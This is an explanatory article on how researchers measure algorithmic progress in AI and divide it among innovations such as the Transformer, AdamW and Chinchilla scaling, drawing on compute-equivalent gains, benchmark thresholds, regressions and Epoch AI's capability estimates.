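# Attributing Algorithmic Progress in AI to Individual Innovations: Historical Records, Ablation and Shapley Decomposition

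## The quantity to be divided: how much compute an innovation saves

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a given level of performance. Attribution is the attempt to divide that fall among the changes of method that produced it, such as a new network design or a better training procedure. Some writers count better training data as algorithmic progress and others do not, so every total needs a note on whether it includes better data.

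In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) extrapolated a 22,000-fold compute saving between 2014 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a more recent analysis from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. Both figures include the effect of better data, and both are rough. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter found yearly estimates with error bars running from about 1.1 times to 300 times.

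Dozens of changes could have contributed to algorithmic progress. Developers altered network designs, training procedures and data sources, often several at once, while also increasing their computing budgets. The historical record therefore shows the total gain but not how much each change contributed, and there is more than one defensible way to divide it. An analyst could credit each change with what a modern system loses without it, what it added when it first appeared, or what it adds on average when the changes are introduced in many different orders. These methods can give quite different answers for the same system.

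### Compute, loss and compute-equivalent gain

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model with N parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) trained on D tokens of text (words or pieces of words), this is roughly 6ND. Most studies of language models measure performance by loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text held back from training, so a lower loss is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss.

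A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as models, data or compute grow. The one that most of this literature builds on comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the errors due to a finite model and a finite dataset, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the DeepMind constants to express the best attainable loss in terms of compute alone. The reducible loss, which is the part above E, then shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −1/6.5, so doubling compute removes only about a tenth of it. A new method that cuts the reducible loss by a tenth with the same compute is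 therefore equivalent to doubling compute, and one that cuts it by 30 percent is equivalent to about a tenfold increase, so small errors in measured loss lead to large errors in the estimated compute savings.

Performance gains are converted to compute because scores on different tests come in different units, and even on one test, equal increases in score are not equal achievements. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that a rise in accuracy from 94.99 to 99.99 percent is far more impressive than one from 89 to 94. They therefore held performance fixed and compared the compute needed to reach it.

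The resulting ratio is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation in four steps:

1. Train a model by the old method with compute C, as efficiently as that method allows, and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the innovation added, and record the better performance.
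3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss and the new method reaches the same loss with 50, the gain is 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain. A developer who spends 100 units on the new method has 200 units of effective compute, because the old method would need 200 units to do as well.

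An innovation's gain is measured relative to an older method, called the reference algorithm. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the Transformer, a network design from 2017, matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute and a stronger system from 2016 with 9 times less. The gain can also depend on the compute budget, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method matches its performance with C/f(C). An innovation is scale-invariant if f is the same at every budget and scale-dependent if it changes. In a made-up example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), the gain rises from 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP to 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

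### Why shares use logarithms

Credit measured in units of compute depends on the order in which innovations happened to arrive. Suppose one innovation has a gain of 2, another has a gain of 5, and neither changes the other's gain. Together they cut a training run from 100 units of compute to 10, a saving of 90. If the twofold innovation arrived first, it saved 50 units and the fivefold one saved 40. In the opposite order, the fivefold innovation would have saved 80 units and the twofold one 10.

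Using logarithms makes each innovation's share independent of the order in which the innovations arrived. Since log 10 = log 2 + log 5, the twofold innovation has a share of 30 percent and the fivefold one 70 percent. Counting how many doublings of efficiency each innovation supplied gives the same shares. Ho and colleagues use this method to estimate that the Transformer, with a 9.6-fold gain, accounts for log 9.6 / log 20,000, or about 23 percent, of nine years of progress.

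An innovation's share of progress can look very different in logarithms than in raw multipliers. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 computing budgets and attribute a factor of 352 to the arrival of the Transformer. That factor is only about a tenth of 3,360, but it makes up 72 percent of the total in logarithms because everything else combined contributes a factor of less than 10. Logarithms do not help when innovations interact, so that the gain from one depends on whether another is already in place.

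### The innovations that recur

The same few innovations come up in nearly every study of language models. The gains given here for the optimizer, normalization and positional encoding are from Gundlach and colleagues, who changed one component at a time in a very small Transformer (3.6 million parameters).

- LSTM (long short-term memory) networks read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary of what came before. They were a standard choice for language modelling before 2017 and often serve as the reference algorithm.
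- The Transformer replaced the running summary with attention, a mechanism by which the network draws directly on all the earlier tokens at once.
- The optimizer is the rule for adjusting parameters during training. AdamW, which sets a separate step size for each parameter, had a gain of 1.67 over the older method, stochastic gradient descent.
- Normalization rescales the values that pass through the network so that they neither explode nor fade away. Applying it before each block of the network, instead of after, had a gain of 1.87.
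- Positional encoding supplies the order of the tokens, which attention would otherwise largely ignore. The newer rotary form had a gain of 1.44 over the sinusoidal form in the original Transformer.
- A mixture of experts divides parts of the network into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so the model can grow without a matching rise in compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not train one. They take a gain of at most about 2 from other people's comparisons.
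- Chinchilla-style balance concerns how to split a budget between model size and data. A 2020 rule by Jared Kaplan and colleagues put most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022, with a model named Chinchilla, that size and data should grow in equal proportion. In the preprint of their paper, Ho and colleagues calculated that the correction saves a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time.

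### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of algorithmic progress often conflate how fast total efficiency rose, what share of the rise belongs to one innovation, and what would have happened without that innovation. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory's training method gains two new components, A and B, and becomes 10 times more efficient in five years, or nearly 1.6 times per year. Removing only A raises the compute needed fourfold, and removing only B raises it fivefold. Giving both components full credit would imply a total gain of 4 × 5 = 20, twice the actual gain, so dividing the credit requires a rule for sharing the overlap. If a rival technique could have done A's job with a gain of 3, the laboratory would have needed only 4/3 as much compute without A, rather than 4 times as much.

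Researchers mostly estimate the overall rate from observational data on models that developers chose to train and publish. They need a compute figure, a performance score and a date for each model, but they don't have to train new ones. This method is weaker for individual innovations. Ho and colleagues could estimate a gain for the Transformer because their data included 103 Transformers and 127 other models, but they say that their approach cannot reliably measure the gains from specific innovations in general and that experiments are better suited to this.

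Researchers usually run an ablation, in which they remove or revert one component and measure the change in performance. This gives the component's gain when all the others are present. A further rule is needed to turn several such gains into shares that add up to the total. One candidate is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a component's marginal contribution over every order in which the components could have been added. The choice of rule is partly a matter of convention, and more training runs cannot settle it.

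Ablations are a poor guide to what would have happened without an innovation. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts weren't designed for it. Researchers without rotary encoding would likewise have tuned the rest of their models around something else. Hernandez and Brown first wanted to estimate what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but gave up because nobody can observe this. The closest substitute they could think of was an expensive experiment in which physicists and mathematicians who didn't know modern methods would work on the same problems in isolation. They settled for the narrower question of how much compute it would take to scale up 2012 models with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more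 clever than that". Answering the wider question requires historical evidence about which alternatives were feasible at the time, and a good deal of judgment.

### What the gain leaves out

Some innovations matter because training fails without them. Hernandez and Brown could not get ShuffleNet, an image classifier, to learn without batch normalization, so they had no ratio to report. Gundlach and colleagues found that some changes to normalization and to the learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the optimizer's steps) saved little compute, though both make training more reliable. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured a gain of 3.7 from six years of changes to model recipes, against 12.0 from better data. They argue that the model work still mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, but their runs stopped at 10^19 FLOP,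 which is too small to test that view.

Operation counts also miss gains in speed. FlashAttention computes attention with less memory traffic. It leaves the number of operations unchanged, yet it made some training set-ups about three times faster in wall-clock time, according to Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes, who disclaims expertise in the subject, places it in a large class of hardware-specific improvements that do not show up in FLOP but matter just as much for cost.

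The cost of running a finished model, known as inference cost, has to be counted separately, as Davidson and colleagues do. Asking a model to reason step by step has a gain above 9 on many benchmarks and needs no extra training, but it makes each answer about 10 times more expensive. On one mathematics benchmark, generating 100 candidate solutions and submitting the one a second model rates highest has a gain above 26, but at 200 times the inference cost. Gains also leave out savings in inference cost. Patel and Han note that grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, does not register as a gain in their study.

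The measure works least well for innovations that give a model new abilities. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of fine-tuning a language model on human demonstrations and preferences, has a gain above 3,900 at following instructions, above 130 on some other language tasks and none at all on many more, so instruction tuning has no single gain. A study that used pretraining loss would find no gain from the method, because that loss measures the model before fine-tuning and, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

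The ratio does not exist when the older method levels off short of the new performance, because no amount of compute would close the gap. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain in such cases as undefined. Hernandez and Brown suspect that abilities achieved for the first time are the largest omission from their own estimate. Their record begins with AlexNet, the image classifier that set a new standard in 2012, so it leaves out the compute that earlier systems would have needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. For example, they think scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to AlphaGo's level at the board game Go could easily have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo did.

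They also count only the final training run. This leaves out the compute used in a long automated search for a network design, so the result is treated the same as a design worked out by hand. It also leaves out the failed runs that a change prevents by making good settings easier to find.

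## Starting from the record: benchmark thresholds and leaderboard steps

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress from history is to fix a level of performance, find the model that had reached it with the least compute by each date, and see how far that compute fell. An analyst can then divide this total among individual innovations by crediting each new record to the technique introduced in its paper, but this step is much weaker.

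### AlexNet's accuracy for 44 times less compute

Hernandez and Brown applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1.28 million training images. Their threshold was 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy, the level that a modern copy of AlexNet reached. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. For each model, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data needed to reach the threshold.

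AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training data at 0.77 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The number of passes fell by a factor of 22 and the operations per image by a factor of 2, so compute fell 44-fold, or by half every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in hardware efficiency, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

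Five models set a new record along the way:

| Model | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total saving over AlexNet | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 | 2.6 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 | 1.8 |

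GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes through the training data to reach the same accuracy. The ShuffleNets reduced training compute mostly by using fewer operations per image.

Papers usually report a model's final accuracy, not the point in training at which it overtook an older model, so Hernandez and Brown retrained 15 of their 16 models from open-source code and got the figure for the other, EfficientNet, from its developers. At first, many models reached the threshold at exactly the 31st pass through the training data, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown replaced these sudden drops with a smooth decline for every model except AlexNet. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 but made no meaningful difference to final accuracy.

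The 44-fold gain also depends on when AlexNet's developers stopped training. The copy had reached 78.8 percent by the 62nd pass, and if the original run had ended there, the gain would have been 30-fold. However, Hernandez and Brown believe their copy started from better initial parameters than the original, which would make the measured gain too small.

### How the threshold drives the answer

Hernandez and Brown worried that their rate might depend on the accuracy they had chosen, so they made a rougher estimate at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger model (92.9 percent top-5). The compute needed to reach that level fell 10-fold in four years, halving every 17 months, which is almost the same as their original rate.

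The agreement does not hold for harder targets. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated halving times for five levels of top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's best guess is correct. AlexNet scores about 63 percent on this measure. The last column converts their halving times into yearly savings.

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time in months | Compute saving per year |
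|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000-fold |

The rate rises slowly up to 84 percent and then very steeply. The last target is just above the roughly 87 percent that the best models of the time achieved without extra training data.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a halving time of nine months from a regression on many published models, which is shorter than the 16-month figure. They think AlexNet's low threshold helps explain the gap. Most of it must come from other differences between the studies, because their own table shows a halving time below eight months even at 60 percent, a target easier than AlexNet's accuracy.

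Hard targets can produce such extreme rates because old methods level off. Suppose an old method's error rate has a floor of 10 percent, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the distance to that floor. If its error is 26 percent with 1 unit of compute, it needs 10 units to reach 18 percent, 1,000 units to reach 12 percent and 10,000 units to reach 11 percent, and it never reaches 10 percent. A newer method with a lower floor will therefore show an ever larger gain as the target approaches 10 percent, even if neither method has improved. Old models can soon reach easy targets with extra compute alone, so less of the progress is attributed to better algorithms.

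### The same method on recent language models

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses thresholds to study language models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and performance scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At every five points on the index, Scher selected the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell each year. The median rate was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. Both figures include the effect of better data.

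The rates at individual thresholds vary far more than these summaries suggest. Two models released five weeks apart give a rate of 2.1-fold a year at a score of 50, while six models released within seven months give about 30,000-fold at 45. The first of the six is Grok 3, an xAI model that used an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with far less estimated compute. Scher accepts that algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. Without Grok 3, the rate at 45 is still more than 3,000-fold a year. Excluding the 45 threshold altogether would cut the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

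With so few points, one model can determine the answer. Three models give a rate of 70-fold a year at a score of 10, but removing one of them can change this to between 1.2-fold and 10 million-fold, depending on which is removed. The method also always selects the model with the lowest compute, so an underestimated compute figure can set the trend, while an overestimated one usually drops out. When Scher included models with less certain compute figures, the rate at a score of 50 rose from 2.1-fold to 2.65 × 10^16-fold a year.

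Short intervals make the problem worse. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around 5 times less training compute. Compounded monthly for a year, that would be a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. Epoch AI's own version of the threshold method gave rates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. Epoch AI put these results in an appendix because it considered them unreliable.

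In the comments on Scher's post, one critic argued that the high rates came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still objected that the results were too sensitive to choices that should not matter much, and that later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks.

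Scher calls the result catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable, and they can train on the outputs of stronger models. Better methods could improve the best systems at a quite different rate.

One of Scher's checks shows that a catch-up figure can combine several kinds of change. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model, outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with 11 times less training compute. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and it generated about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Some of the compute saved in training is therefore needed later to run the model. The newer model also has a different architecture and different training data, and the comparison cannot separate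 their effects.

Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The more dramatic number has been cited more widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold.

### Crediting each record to its technique

On a logarithmic scale, GoogLeNet accounts for 39 percent of the 44-fold gain in vision and EfficientNet for about 16 percent. Each is a complete system containing many changes, so a list of records doesn't show how much each change contributed.

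Hernandez and Brown attempted a rough division by technique. They credited GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain to sparsity (leaving out many of a network's possible connections) because its designers named sparsity as their main inspiration. They assumed that ShuffleNet's 25-fold gain came from sparsity, batch normalization and residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer). If sparsity again contributed a factor of 4.3, the other two together contributed a factor of 5.8. They gave this estimate little weight, noting that authors have an incentive to emphasise what is new in their work and that a more thorough study would have removed the features one at a time while controlling for model size.

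Changing only a model's size can save as much compute as a new design. Shrinking ResNet-50 with EfficientNet's scaling rule reduced the compute it needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 2.1, more than the factor of 1.8 by which EfficientNet beat the previous record.

A list of records can omit a technique that later record holders use, such as residual connections. ResNets introduced them in 2015, but ResNet-50 needed almost twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to match AlexNet, so it never held the record. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet, which later held it, both use residual connections. Batch normalization has no entry of its own either, although its inventors reported a 14-fold cut in the operations needed to match an earlier image classifier. Other techniques help only when more compute is available. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature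 Vision Transformer, a design from the 2020s, performed poorly when limited to the compute of a network from 1989.

Most leaderboards rank models by performance regardless of compute, so gains that come from using more compute can be mistaken for improvements in design. VGG-11 would count as an advance over AlexNet because its final accuracy was higher, even though it needed 1.4 times more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

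Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models by users' votes. The site allowed a few companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the live site confirmed that a developer could gain an advantage this way even with identical or nearly identical versions.

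### When the old method gets equal tuning

The clearest evidence that leaderboards can lead people to credit the wrong cause comes from language modelling just before the Transformer became dominant. By 2016, two newer designs had overtaken the LSTM on Penn Treebank, a small standard text dataset. One was the recurrent highway network, and the other was NAS, which came from an automated search through thousands of candidates. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested whether the newer designs were better or had just been tuned more carefully.

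They gave all three designs the same parameter budgets and tuned them with the same automatic program, which adjusted the learning rate, the model's proportions and several safeguards against memorising the training text. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on Penn Treebank, with model sizes in millions of parameters.

| Design | Best earlier published result | Retuned, at 24 million |
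|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 62.4 (54 million) | 59.7 |

The ranking reversed. Even an LSTM with 10 million parameters reached 59.6, better than the published NAS model with more than five times as many. The LSTM's lead over both rivals exceeds the 1.0 gap that Melis and colleagues treated as statistically robust. Another team working at the same time got an LSTM down to 57.3.

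On Wikitext-2, a dataset about twice the size, the LSTM won by a wider margin, with a perplexity of 65.9 against 69.8 for NAS and 75.6 for the highway network. The three were nearly level on Enwik8, where the models predict single characters. The LSTM did slightly worse there than the best published highway network, probably because Melis and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long.

They could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well, which left less room for improvement. Details that rarely appear in a paper's title had large effects. Removing one form of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the best LSTM's perplexity by 6.2 points, more than its 3.9-point lead over the highway network.

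The study does not give compute-equivalent gains, because it compared models with equal numbers of parameters on small datasets. It also does not make every leaderboard step suspect, because uneven tuning matters most when researchers compare closely matched designs. Melis and colleagues observe that when neural language models first displaced older methods, the gains were large enough to hold up despite careless comparisons.

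Poorly tuned baselines still inflate claims about newer methods. Inventors of new optimizers have commonly reported training language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than with AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could make training up to twice as fast. With AdamW properly tuned, none of the ten alternatives was more than 1.4 times faster, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The ranking could also change during a run, so a comparison halfway through might favor an optimizer that ends up behind.

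*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cites later large-scale tests in which two of the newer optimizers, Muon and SOAP, still beat AdamW, though the size of the gain depends heavily on the test procedure. Fixing the tuning procedure in advance, as the AlgoPerf competition does, can make such comparisons fairer. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), the competition's two winning entries trained networks 28 percent and 8 percent faster than their baselines.

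## Fitting a statistical model to many published systems

Threshold studies rely on the few models that set a record at one level of performance. A regression fits a single formula to every published model with the necessary figures, so the result doesn't depend on one threshold and a single unusual model affects it less. However, the analyst has to assume how performance depends on compute, data and time, and a wrong assumption can distort the result.

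### From a scaling law to a yearly rate

The procedure has four steps:

1. Gather published models with known training compute (or parameter counts), dataset sizes, publication dates and scores on a common test.
2. Choose a scaling law that relates performance to compute and data.
3. Add a time trend, so that a newer model can outperform an older one that had the same resources.
4. Fit the formula to the models, then divide the coefficient on time by the coefficient on compute.

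In the simplest version, compute (C) is the only resource and Y is the year of publication:

ln(reducible loss) = constant − a ln C − gY

The coefficient a is the fall in log loss for each unit increase in ln C, and g is the yearly fall in log loss when compute stays the same. Raising ln C by g/a lowers the loss as much as waiting one year. A year of progress is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(g/a), and the compute needed for a given loss halves every (a/g) ln 2 years.

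The method divides by a, the return to compute, so a small error in a can greatly change the estimated rate of progress. If a and g are both 0.1, progress is 2.7-fold a year. If a is really 0.05, the same g implies 7.4-fold a year.

The time trend reflects everything that changed over the years except the quantities of compute and data. This includes network designs, training procedures, data quality and how researchers ran the tests, so the trend does not measure algorithms directly.

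### Image classifiers: a doubling every nine months

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this method to 124 models tested on ImageNet. They took at most three models from any paper and left out later re-implementations and designs that came from automated searches. Their formula treats accuracy as the product of two terms, one for compute and one for data:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year (Year − 2012) + α_compute ln(compute)

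D = β₁ + β_year (Year − 2012) + β_data ln(images)

P is top-1 accuracy, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. C and D are effective compute and effective data, both on a log scale. Compute is measured in multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, and the number of images in multiples of its 1.28 million. Because the two terms are multiplied, a shortage of either resource limits accuracy, however plentiful the other is. When accuracy is high, the error rate is approximately e^−C + e^−D, which has the same form as the DeepMind scaling law but with compute in place of model size.

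| Coefficient | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| α_year (time, compute term) | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| α_compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β_year (time, data term) | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| β_data | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

Dividing 0.159 by 0.154 gives 1.03, so effective compute grew by a factor of e^1.03, or 2.8, each year, doubling about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu's headline doubling time is slightly longer, at 8.95 months, because it is the mean over many refits to randomly resampled versions of the dataset. The 95 percent interval runs from 3.55 to 25.40 months, which corresponds to yearly growth of 10-fold down to 1.4-fold.

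The time coefficient in the data term is too close to zero to show any effect. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that new methods mainly helped developers get more out of compute. They use Shapley values to divide the accuracy gains among algorithms, compute and data. Their formula includes the number of images but not their quality, so any improvement in quality would also appear in the time trends.

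With so few models, quite different sets of coefficients fitted the data almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added a mild assumption that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Without it, about 5 percent of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic values for the return to data. They also assumed a constant yearly rate of progress because they had too few early models to estimate each year separately. Their result is therefore not evidence that progress was steady.

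They suggest that their rate is faster than Hernandez and Brown's partly because it includes improvements in the software that runs neural networks on graphics chips. But faster software does not change the number of operations, so it could affect their result only for models whose compute they estimated from training time by assuming a rate of chip utilisation, often 30 percent.

### Language models: the 22,000-fold estimate

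Ho and colleagues adapted the approach to language. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers, with perplexity scores on Penn Treebank or on one of two sets of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. About 231 models had all the figures they needed, and a limit of three models per paper removed roughly 50 of those. They then added time trends to both parts of the DeepMind scaling law:

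L = (A/N^α) e^(−α_year (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) e^(−β_year (Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and Y₀ is a reference year. Their preferred version leaves out the irreducible loss because they could not estimate it well from their data. Among the coefficients, only A and B differ between the three tests.

The parameters needed for a given performance halve every T_N = (α/α_year) ln 2 years, and the data needed halve every T_D = (β/β_year) ln 2 years. Compute is roughly 6ND, so these two halving rates add to give the rate for compute, 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

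In their preprint, Ho and colleagues estimate α at 0.068 and α_year at 0.004 for parameters, which gives a halving time of almost 12 years. For data, they estimate β at 0.040 and β_year at 0.036, which gives a little over nine months. The combined halving time is 8.7 months, close to the median of 8.4 months that they obtained by resampling.

The split between data and parameter efficiency is unreliable because neither time coefficient is statistically significant on its own. Taken literally, these numbers mean that nearly all the progress came from using data more efficiently. In the resampled fits, a high value for one coefficient usually came with a low value for the other, so the total was much more stable than its parts. Anson Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters. The method also cannot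 distinguish better data from better use of the same data, so the total includes both.

The halving time estimated by Ho and colleagues changed between versions of their paper. The preprint gave 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3. In the published version, the preferred formula gave 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3, and the median across all the formulas was 7.5 months. The published abstract gives about eight months, with an interval of around 2 to 22.

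Ho and colleagues compared about 90 formulas by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the rest. Their preferred formula explained about 91 percent of the variation in the left-out scores. Some formulas whose scaling exponents changed over time did nearly as well, at 88 to 91 percent. The data therefore provide little basis for choosing between a gain that is the same at every compute budget and one that grows with compute.

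The 22,000-fold figure comes from compounding. At 7.5 months per halving, the nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. The period starts in 2014 because the earliest model in the dataset with known training compute dates from that year. Gundlach and colleagues give the same total for 2012–2023, but the rate they quote, 2.83-fold a year, would give about 93,000-fold over those eleven years.

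Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty. A halving time of 6.1 months would give a total gain of about 210,000-fold, and the ends of the interval around that estimate would give 750-fold and 7 billion-fold. Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive and note that they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their dataset. Early researchers rarely trained models with enough compute for such a comparison. According to Ho and colleagues, the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period, which is more than half of the growth in effective compute on a log scale.

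Differences in testing add further noise. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10 percent. Splitting words into smaller pieces lowered one LSTM's perplexity by about 30 percent without changing the network. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, equivalent to almost four years of progress at that rate. By a rough calculation, the trend towards giving models longer passages of text lowered loss by 10 to 60 percent of the amount that algorithmic progress did.

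Ho and colleagues think these inconsistencies are too small to explain the whole trend. When they added a term for vocabulary size, the halving time fell only from 6.1 to 5.5 months.

### Measuring the return to compute separately

Compute budgets and methods improved together, so it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, the 2025 analysis from Epoch AI, addresses this by measuring the return to compute within families of models that share a training method.

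The analysis starts by putting models on a common scale, because most tests become too easy within a year or two. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using this formula:

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b controls how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The fit uses neither dates nor compute, so the capability scores do not depend on an assumed trend in either.

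Epoch AI then related capability to training compute F:

C_m = k ln F + b

Here k is the return to compute and b measures the quality of the model's algorithms and data. Epoch AI had enough data to estimate k for three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models of different sizes, and the average was 0.168. It then fixed k at this value, calculated b for the other models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. This implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The calculation excludes models known to be distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model, but it still includes gains from better data and from some improvements made after the main training run.

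The table shows how much the answer depends on k. The value of k in the last row follows from the other two numbers in that row.

| Source of k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly compute saving (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6-fold |
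| All models, ignoring dates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |
| All models, with a time trend | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20-fold (7 to 40) |

Ignoring dates makes k too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the regression attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. Adding a time trend is meant to fix this, but compute and date are so closely correlated that the regression cannot reliably separate their effects. Switching between these two regressions changes the estimate from 2.7-fold to 20-fold a year on the same capability scores.

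The family method avoids that problem but relies on only twelve models, all from one company. Epoch AI is suspicious of the low k for LLaMA 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without the LLaMA 3.1 family, the estimate would be about 4-fold or 5-fold a year. The method also assumes that new algorithms raise b and leave k unchanged, so their gains are the same at every scale. Epoch AI had too little data to test this.

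The estimate also depends on the choice of models. When Epoch AI followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, its central estimate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold a year.

### Estimating the effect of the Transformer

A regression can estimate the effect of one innovation if many models use it and many do not. Ho and colleagues included a constant in their formula that multiplies the predicted loss of Transformers only. In the preprint, Transformers had a loss 4.6 percent lower than other models with the same number of parameters, amount of data and publication date (95 percent interval: 3.0 to 7.0).

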